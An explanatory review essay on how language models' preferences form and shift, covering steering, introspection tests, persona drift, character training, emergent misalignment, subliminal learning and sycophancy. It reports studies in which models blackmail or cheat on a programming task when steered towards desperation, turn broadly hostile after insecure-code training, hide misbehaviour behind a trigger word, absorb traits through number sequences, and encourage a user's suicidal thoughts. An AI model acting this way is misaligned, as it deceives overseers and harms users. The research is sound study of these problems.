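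The researchers used steering to test whether the model uses the two directions separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0. This result doesn't settle the question, because the starting rates made it almost inevitable. The model already agreed with every true claim and practically no false ones. Even if it had only one general tendency to agree, strengthening that tendency could raise only agreement with false claims, and weakening it could lower only agreement with true ones. Those were the two changes the researchers tested.

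Their tests on other benchmarks are fairer, and the effects there were smaller. On a set of common misconceptions, where the model began by agreeing with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour at least 4.5 times as much as it changed the others. For steering towards genuine agreement, the ratio was at least 2.9. In conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in about a quarter of a turn sooner, while steering towards genuine agreement hardly affected the timing. But both made the model reverse its position slightly more often, by 0.14 reversals per conversation for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement. There is therefore good evidence that the network represents the two kinds of agreement separately, but weaker evidence that they are separate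 in its behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and that steering it away from them made it harsher. Their single sycophancy score doesn't distinguish whether the warm states made the model believe the user, agree without believing, or only soften its disagreement, which are different problems for someone trying to make a model resist bad arguments.

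### What a model is poised to say

Probes find what a researcher looks for. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to read activations without choosing a concept in advance. They measured how a small change to the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* affects the final layer at the same or any later position *t*′, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

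*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, then applying the step that normally turns the final layer's output into words, gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce. An activation might lead to a certain word only in one unusual prompt, so the averaging keeps words that the activation would tend to produce in many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one.

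Gurnee and colleagues found that the model also reasons with these representations. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) singles out an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta. Yet it continued the passage in Spanish. So the representation guided the model's answers and inferences but not its routine continuation of the text. Testing only one of these would have made the representation seem to control either everything or nothing.

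This could help explain why a model's stated preferences sometimes fail to predict what it does. If the model uses one set of representations to answer questions about itself and others to do routine work, changing the first might not affect the second. But nobody has tested the donation or writing tasks this way.

The lists of words are easy to over-interpret. When researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against the model's preferences, "BUT" appeared in the readout, and when the model failed to suppress a thought, "damn" appeared. Strictly, this shows only that the activation made those words more likely, as it might for a character in a novel. The method also finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the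 findings on an open-weight model.

### What a model's reports about itself are worth

Asking a language model what it prefers is an unreliable way to find out, because models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives. Lindsey argues that this text shows them how to act as if they could introspect, whether or not they can. Post-training then rewards some ways of talking about oneself over others. When a user asked the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how they felt about being withdrawn from service, the base model said that it had no personal desires or fears about its existence. The finished model said that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Neither answer is good evidence of what the model prefers, since each could be what its training made likely.

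A model's report about itself can also be true without self-examination. For example, a model may correctly say that it is a transformer because its developers taught it to. Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier words. It must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, rather than just output whatever word the state makes likely.

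To test this, he told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He made the vector for each thought by recording the activation for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activation for other words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had mentioned the word. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

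Unlike conversation, the test can separate detection from inference. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then said it had found the thought, much as a person might notice a slip of the tongue. Even in successful trials, the researchers could verify only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. The model may have invented its remarks about how the thought felt. Lindsey had no direct evidence for the fourth condition, and he stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

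*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models, with 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The table below shows how often the model claimed to detect a concept with and without an injection. The last two columns are calculated from these rates and assume an injection in half of all trials.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Claimed detection after an injection | Claimed detection without one | Chance that a "yes" is right | Chance that a "no" is right |
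|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% | about 49% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| After post-training, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 72% |

The finished model's "yes" was reliable, but its "no" was hardly more accurate than chance. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse had also taught them to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusal raised the detection rate for injected patterns sixfold, but also caused a few false alarms. In the part of the mechanism they traced, some features produce "no" by default, and other features suppress them in response to the injected pattern. So a denial may mean only that nothing was strong enough to overcome the default.

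But the base model could not tell the two kinds of trial apart, so post-training does not simply hide an ability the model already had. In another model, OLMo, the ability appeared only after a stage of training that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. Training on approved answers alone did not produce it, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers made the model worse at telling the trials apart. The kind of training that teaches a model which answers people like also seems to let it report a disturbance accurately.

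It is less clear that models know what they have detected. In Gemma, noticing an injection and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes the view that this kind of introspection does not depend on content. Similarly, Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed injected vectors with no obvious meaning but gave them names such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", which he suspects it made up. Gemma's reports stayed free of false alarms when the researchers swapped or removed the speakers' roles. But when they presented the test as a story or as a conversation between Alice and Bob, the model claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected, apparently because it was writing what fit the scene.

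A model that can notice the word "bread" may still not know what it prefers. A comparable test for preferences would use steering to make one randomly chosen activity more attractive, leave the others unchanged, and ask the model which preference had changed. In some runs, researchers would change nothing. If the model usually picked the right activity and rarely reported a change when there was none, its statements about what it likes would deserve some trust, at least in similar settings. People might not do well on such a test. Dehaene and colleagues mention research on choice blindness, in which people tricked about which option they chose often explain a choice they never made.

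Training a model to describe itself in a certain way can also change the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" now appeared among its internal representations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. A self-description that comes from training may therefore be true because of that training, so its origin isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

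### Whose state is it?

If adding "desperate" makes a model more likely to blackmail someone, and subtracting it makes blackmail less likely, the model has a functional state, meaning an internal state with certain causes and effects. This gives representationalists part of the evidence they demand about what lies behind a choice. But the assistant in the blackmail test was called Alex, and a role-play theorist can say the network represented Alex's desperation and wrote what a desperate Alex would do.

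The emotion vectors give that reading a good deal of support. Sofroniew and colleagues derived them from stories about invented people, and found that nearly the same directions represent the emotions of whoever is speaking, whether that is the user, the Assistant or someone called "Person 1". Nor did the researchers find a mood that persists between sentences. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful line, but these vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. (A model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.)

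Sofroniew and colleagues accept that these vectors are part of the machinery for modelling characters, but argue that the vectors still matter. The model does its work as one of these characters, the Assistant. A novelist can imagine a desperate thief without stealing anything, but a model that writes a desperate assistant's email may also send it. This gives developers a good reason to care about such a state, but a weaker reason to call it the model's own, since an agent told to play a ruthless trader would also act on what it wrote.

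A difference between how a network treats the Assistant and how it treats everyone else would be better evidence of ownership, and Gurnee and colleagues report some differences of this kind. After post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as concern for safety, appear in the network while it is still processing the user's message. When the model plays a character other than Claude, "fictional" appears in the readout. Proponents of the role-play view can explain the word as a label for the genre, but they must also explain why post-training makes one character's reactions appear during another speaker's turn.

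Lindsey's experiment with planted words is even harder to reconcile with the view that only the text matters. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended and explained why it had said it. The visible conversation was the same both times, so the model's claim to have meant the word depended on its earlier internal state. A defender of role-play can still attribute the intention to a character, but that character now depends on the model's internal state as well as the text.

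The results so far fit both the dispositional and the role-play predictions. The dispositional prediction is that some internal states track what the model favours and change its choices, and the role-play prediction is that such states represent characters. Both can be true if post-training has made one character, the Assistant, the network's default, as Marks and colleagues propose. On that account, it makes little practical difference whether a preference belongs to the model or to the Assistant until the model takes on another role.

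### Is it felt?

Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not show that models feel anything. Gurnee and colleagues study access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, and take no position on how it relates to subjective experience. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates access consciousness by contrasting planning where to shop with adjusting one's posture, which the brain does without our noticing.

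The case for taking the further step comes from the global workspace theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop it, hold that being conscious of something is just having it enter a system that shares it widely with other processes. The system doesn't have to be made of neurons. They require a machine to make information globally available and to monitor itself, and they see clear signs of the first in Claude and preliminary signs of the second. Anyone who accepts their theory can't say that a model could perform these functions perfectly and still lack feeling.

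Even so, they urge caution. The brain sustains a thought through loops of activity that are largely absent from a language model, which also has no body and no lasting memory of events. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and either fully or not at all, and the evidence for this in Claude is still incomplete. Others object to the theory itself. Some hold that emotions are fundamentally states of the body, in which case a model has the concept of fear but no body to feel it with. Someone who thinks that experience is more than information being available in the workspace can accept every measurement and still deny that the model feels anything.

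Workspace theory holds that most of what drives people's behaviour is unconscious, so even a supporter of the theory would not accept a steering result as enough to show that a state is conscious. When researchers steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated on its programming task but showed no sign of desperation in what it wrote. Dehaene and Naccache would need evidence that the model could also report that state and reason with it before counting it as conscious.

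## How long an influence lasts

A model that researchers steer in one conversation behaves normally in the next, because steering leaves its weights unchanged. A model that yields to an argument also normally starts its next conversation with its original view. In people, by contrast, one conversation can have lasting effects. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that talking with voters on their doorsteps durably reduced prejudice against transgender people.

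The largest difference between influencing people and influencing models is how long the influence lasts. In a model, this depends mainly on where the system stores the influence.

| Duration | Where the influence lies | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The latest message and how it puts the question | A message on another subject |
| A long conversation | All the text so far, including the model's own replies | A new conversation, or the loss of early text from the context |
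| Stored memory | Notes that the system saves and shows the model again | Deleting or correcting the notes |
| Training | The weights | Further training, if it works, or going back to an earlier copy of the weights |

### Within a conversation

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reports some of the largest measured shifts. The researchers asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer doubtful requests, had them debate another model for ten rounds, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the questions and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9%. When the other model tried only to persuade, by supplying facts, GPT-5 changed its position on 72.7%. The researchers chose doubtful requests on which the two models disagreed, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for questions in general.

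The researchers also tested behavior by giving models tasks in which each available action implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view of veganism. After a debate, GPT-5 acted differently on 40.6% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet on 40.0%. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, while behavior kept changing as the conversation got longer. Someone who checked only Claude's stated positions would therefore have underestimated how much the debate affected it.

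Models also changed their answers when nobody argued with them. After reading up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors, Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political survey questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%. But GPT-5's net shift was only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative answers after conservative texts and 1.4 points towards progressive answers after progressive ones. About a third of its changed answers therefore moved away from the views it had read, so some of the changes probably reflected unstable answers rather than influence. When models researched the topics on the web instead, they changed fewer stated positions, perhaps because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

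To find out what caused the shifts, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. With conservative texts and a selected set of questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text and 83% to 90% with up to 200 sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that the broad framing mattered more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough, as we would expect if the model picked up the author's stance, which shows on nearly every page of a political book.

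A model can also move away from its default persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted its average activations in those roles from its average when it answered as itself. This gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A high value along it means the model is close to its default persona.

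Another language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

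In a separate test, the researchers assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the default Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone didn't determine harm, though, because the demon role led to more of it than the angel role, and the two were about equally far from the Assistant.

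Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. On this evidence, a coding question in the middle of a therapy conversation should bring the model most of the way back, and much of the drift would be an influence that lasts one reply rather than one that builds up. The analysis can't establish this, because messages about coding came from conversations about coding, so the effect of the latest message was mixed with the effect of earlier ones. Switching the subject halfway through a conversation would separate the two.

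The researchers could also hold a model near its default. At several layers, they corrected the activation *h* whenever its value along the axis *v* fell below a floor *τ*:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

If the model's position on the axis falls below the floor, the correction adds the difference; otherwise the last term is zero and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability, so a model's position on the axis helps cause its behaviour. The correction lasts only as long as someone applies it.

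### Stored memory

Many assistants can now save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. The agents in Park and colleagues' simulated town had this kind of memory. The system puts the saved text back into the context without changing the weights, so memory extends a conversation's influence by carrying part of its text forward.

The system's notes determine which parts of an influence carry over. If a note records that the model and the user agreed to avoid risky investments, the conclusion carries over, but the argument for it may be lost. People also remember conclusions after forgetting the reasons, but they can't erase a conclusion at will. A user can delete the note, which should remove its influence completely unless copies remain, as they did with the falsehood planted on the agents' message board.

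There is little direct evidence of how far stored notes shift a model's preferences. The study of accumulated context cites memory features as a reason for concern, but it measured beliefs right after each task, so it does not show whether the shifts fade. Researchers could persuade a group of models of some conclusion, let each model write its own notes, and start new conversations with only those notes in view. A second group would get the same notes with the conclusion removed. If the two groups answered differently, the recorded conclusion would be responsible. Adding weeks of unrelated notes would then show whether other text weakens the influence.

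### Training a character

Developers who want an influence to last change the model's weights. The large companies train their assistants to have a certain character but don't publish the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a complete method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

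For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A second model, the teacher, read the constitution and answered a large set of prompts in character. The student answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Training then taught the student to prefer the teacher's answer *y*₊ to its own answer *y*₋, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation. In its basic form, the method lowers the quantity

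*L* = −log *σ*( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*₊|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*₋|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

Here *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that scales the comparison. *L* falls as the student favours the teacher's answer over its own more strongly than it did before training. The formula does not include any reason for preferring one answer to the other.

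In the last stage, the student wrote about itself, producing 10,000 reflections, such as a long encyclopaedia entry on its character and values, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both speakers. The researchers then trained it on these 12,000 texts. They wanted the model to fill in details of the character that the constitution left out. For example, one Llama trained to be nonchalant said its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

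Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it. To avoid relying on self-description, they had another model judge from the reply which trait it had chosen. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving constitution. Training also pushed down opposing traits that the constitution never mentioned, so the models had learned more than the traits it listed.

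The researchers then tried to break the characters by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier guessed from each reply which character the model had. Characters created by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Those created by steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, and those created by training held up best on average across the three models.

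In a harder test, the original model answered first and the trained one had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier scores (1 is perfect) were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after the first stage of training, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after both stages. The lower scores after the first stage show how strongly a single earlier reply can return a model to its original behavior, even after some training.

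These tests mostly measure manner. A model that stays sarcastic when told to be itself has become sarcastic by default, which is a disposition but hardly a preference about outcomes. The malicious character gives some evidence about conduct. Its constitution called for plausible but misleading advice, and after training on it, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. But the training examples already contained subtly wrong answers, so the model didn't have to generalise far. All three models are also much smaller than the assistants most people use.

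### Narrow training, broad change

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the full report of the flawed-code experiment that supported the persona selection model. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no comment. It then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers after training was about 50%.

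The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They chose the eight questions to bring it out, so 20% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and they say that such tests may not predict practical harm. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them but showed no such general hostility, whereas the model trained on insecure code usually still refused them.

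Even when an influence changes a model's weights, its effect can depend on context. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences, often including 666 and 911, that a model had written under instructions to be evil. The trained model's answers were more misaligned when the format of the question was closer to that of the training data. Similarly, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in strings of Python code. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the user's message, so a tester who never used the word would have found nothing wrong.

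Since the first report in February 2025, other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of data, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also appears in a base model, so it doesn't depend on post-training. That comparison is slightly unclear because the base model answered everything in code, and a script that pops up the message "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

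The cause is still unsettled. One possibility is that training on bad code strengthens an internal feature, which researchers have labelled a "toxic persona", and that unrelated questions then activate it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. Using activations recorded as a model read a question before the narrow training, they could partly predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This fits the idea that the training brings out something the model acquired in pre-training. They also varied the training schedule, but could not teach the model the narrow task without the broad damage.

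The damage is not always permanent. Betley and colleagues describe later work in which a fairly small amount of training on harmless examples, even on another subject, notably reduced the damage. But trained preferences sometimes resist later training.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Training can change a model's preferences even when the data seem to have no content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only replies made of digits and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training, an effect they call subliminal learning.

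Misalignment passed on in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from models that had learned from harmless code. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems transmitted the misalignment almost as well.

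The preference for owls passed reliably only between models with the same starting weights, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message that any capable model could pick up. It passed in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Training GPT-4.1 nano on the number sequences had a large effect, but putting them in its context had none. A stored note could not reproduce the effect of training, because the model would only read it.

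Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In outline, suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change *Δ*. On any input, its output then differs by about *JΔ*, where *J* records how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*, where *η* is the step size. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

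(student's step) · *Δ* = *η* |*JΔ*|² ≥ 0

The student therefore can't move against the teacher's change and will nearly always move partly along it, whatever the input. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and the guarantee fails. The theorem covers only one very small step, though, and doesn't predict the size of the effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is trained, at least in models with public weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a training method that takes less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared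 when the researchers trained all the weights.

The influence also depended on the system prompt. Researchers trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When tested under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. Under a prompt that called it Qwen, the rate was about 1%. In models trained under the Qwen prompt, switching the correction off at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Models trained towards wolves also often named the wolverine, which suggests that the training partly passed on a tendency towards the word itself.

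Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models, where the effect is strongest and most consistent, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. Subliminal learning is therefore well established in those models under the conditions Cloud and colleagues used, but researchers dispute how far it extends to other models and training methods. Cloud and colleagues also leave open whether training on harmless data can reverse the effect.

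### Habit, persuasion and upbringing

Training resembles habit more than it resembles the other ways people form preferences. Each training example changes the weights slightly to make the approved answer more likely, even without a reason to prefer it. People can also come to like a morning walk by taking one every day. Habits depend on their setting too. Someone who always smokes with coffee may not want a cigarette at the gym. Similarly, the Qwen model liked wolves only under the name it had trained with.

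Persuasion is a poorer match for training. A persuaded person weighs an argument and keeps the conclusion, whereas a model can respond to an argument in conversation but normally keeps only what it learned in training. During training, the student model that learned to prefer the loving answer never had to consider whether that answer was better. The stage in which a model writes about its own values is closer to persuasion, because the model states those values before training on them, but the method still gives it no way to reject a value it finds unconvincing.

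Character training is more like upbringing. Both shape general dispositions through examples and approval, mostly before the model or child has to act alone. But a child argues back and keeps learning from later experience, while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed until its developers train it again. Researchers can also repeat the training from the same starting point, as Maiya and colleagues did eleven times, which parents can't do with a child.

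Emergent misalignment has a partial counterpart in people. A clerk who starts falsifying accounts may come to see himself as dishonest and cheat elsewhere too, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict. But he is unlikely to start praising Nazis, which the model trained on insecure code sometimes did. If the persona selection model is right, this is because the clerk's one life history limits what he can become, while the network can draw on the many kinds of villain in its training text.

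Subliminal learning has no obvious human counterpart. *Out-of-context and out-of-scope* (2026) compares a related training effect with subliminal priming, in which people see a word too briefly to notice it. In a laboratory study by Karremans and colleagues, flashing a drink's brand name made thirsty participants more likely to choose that drink. But the flashed word named the drink, whereas the owl-loving model's numbers didn't refer to owls or anything else. The numbers influenced the second model because it started with the same weights as the first, a starting point that no two human brains share.

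## Designing interventions

Research on people is a good source of hypotheses about what will change a model's behaviour, but only tests on the model can show whether they hold. A developer who relied only on human psychology might expect effects that models don't show, and would never have looked for preferences passed on through strings of numbers.

Preselected products and popularity labels sway shopping agents, as research on human shoppers suggested they would. Increasing an agent's reasoning does not reliably protect it from these nudges, though many people would expect it to. Halimeh and colleagues found that more reasoning weakened the effect of preselected products on average but slightly strengthened that of the labels. They conclude that reasoning redirects the influence instead of removing it. A company that tested this intervention only on preselected products would miss the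 increase in the labels' effect.

Someone who wants a model to behave differently can change its instructions, the interfaces it uses, the group of agents it works in, or its training.

### Instructions and room to reason

Instructions are the easiest thing to change and to undo. They work best when they bear directly on the decision, as when Yamin and colleagues told models how serious it was to miss an illness. But assigning models an agreeable role changed their questionnaire answers without changing how much they deferred.

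Instructions against sycophancy can also make models defer less to trustworthy sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim came either from the user or from a trustworthy source, such as a textbook. In half the questions, the model had been wrong and the claim was right. Prompts that warned only about deferring to the user made the models follow both the user and the trustworthy source less. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

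Models differ from each other in the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave a credible source hardly more weight than a user's opinion, adopting the source's answer 27% of the time and the user's 21%. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the source's answer 98% of the time and the user's 78%, so comparing only the rates for users' answers makes Opus 5 look far more dependable.

Opus 5's rates may also be low because it held its original answers firmly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate of changed answers depends on both how far a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a claim moves two models equally, multiplying the odds of the rival answer by 20 in each. A model that was 90% sure of its own answer will switch, because the odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of that answer to 9 to 20. A model that was 99% sure will not, because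 the odds are still 99 to 20 in favour.

Telling a model that the user won't see its answer probably wouldn't help much. Shapira and colleagues tried this, and a user's false claim had about the same effect whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. Publicity did matter in the vote between a banana and an apple, but that question had no right answer. In the false-claim test, the researchers told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness counted towards their score, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

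How much a model may write before it commits to an answer is easily overlooked, but it can change an intervention's effect. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small open models with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The challenge raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points under the longer limit and made no significant difference under the shorter one, but a test that counted only abandoned right answers would favour the shorter limit.

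Whether challenges help depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by

*Δ* = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

so challenges help only when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%. On the Chinese nursing examination, where challenges made every system less accurate, Gemini 2.0 Pro's published counts imply a threshold of about 60%, and it started at 86%.

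Lee also told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, the instruction had no measurable effect.

### The interfaces that agents use

A company can often control a page more easily than an agent's response to it. If the agent buys from the company's own catalogue, the company can leave every product unselected and shuffle the order. An agent that shops on other websites sees what their designers put there, which is why Halimeh and colleagues treat interface design as a governance matter for any organisation that delegates decisions to agents. A program between the page and the agent could clear preselections, but someone would have to update it whenever the sites changed. Removing customer ratings is harder to justify, since they may be informative.

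Interfaces also show a model where information comes from. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models evidence for the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers after reading the note and 40.0% when the same content came as the user's opinion. The other three models showed the same pattern. Passing documents to a model as documents, instead of pasting them into the user's message, should help it learn from them.

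It should also make false documents more persuasive, and labels of origin are easy to fake. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to adopt a false answer when a lookup tool returned it. Most were nearly as likely to do so when a user merely said the tool had returned it. An interface that marks genuine tool results gives little protection if the model also believes unmarked claims about what a tool returned.

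### Groups of agents

When agents can read each other's answers, an early mistake can spread. The simplest safeguard is to collect an answer from every agent before it sees the others'. Suppose seven agents answer a yes/no question and each is right 60% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right about 71% of the time, compared with 60% if six of them copy the first. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The method also takes more computation, and no agent can build on another's discovery until the answers are shared.

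In that second round, the designer must decide whether to show each agent its own first answer. Gemma changed its answer less often when it could see its first one. Showing the first answer would make an agent less likely to switch to a majority's wrong answer, but also less likely to correct its own mistake.

Another option is to hide who gave each answer. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested followed their own group more than unlabelled peers, and followed outsiders less. Hiding identities should therefore reduce conformity when the mistaken majority are from the agent's own group, but increase it when they are outsiders. It should also stop a correct outsider from making models more likely to follow their own group's error, as happened in the tests. That effect matters for teams that mix models from several companies, where the agent that spots a mistake may well be an outsider.

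The majorities in these comparisons were always wrong, so we can't tell from them how hiding identities affects the spread of right answers. Anonymity also hides expertise, which the group may need. Agents can also form identities without labels. Soffer and colleagues mention that the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 called themselves "the swarm" and pressed each other to conform to the group's norms. A designer who removed the labels would therefore still have to read the messages. Asking each agent to reason before it answers is simpler, and it halved conformity to unlabelled peers.

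### Training against sycophancy

Training a model against sycophancy by rewarding it for keeping right answers under pressure can teach it to distrust users in general. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on anti-sycophancy examples accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections, while models rewarded for careful reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

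Ma and colleagues found the same problem with direct preference optimisation, the method that Maiya and colleagues used for character training. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in to unsupported pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its answers about 50 points less often when given good evidence. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence worked better, but it still failed to improve both skills in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

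This trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, training the same Llama model only to resist pressure improved both its resistance and its use of evidence. But training against pressure made Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave in to begin with, give in more on all four datasets, so developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will help another.

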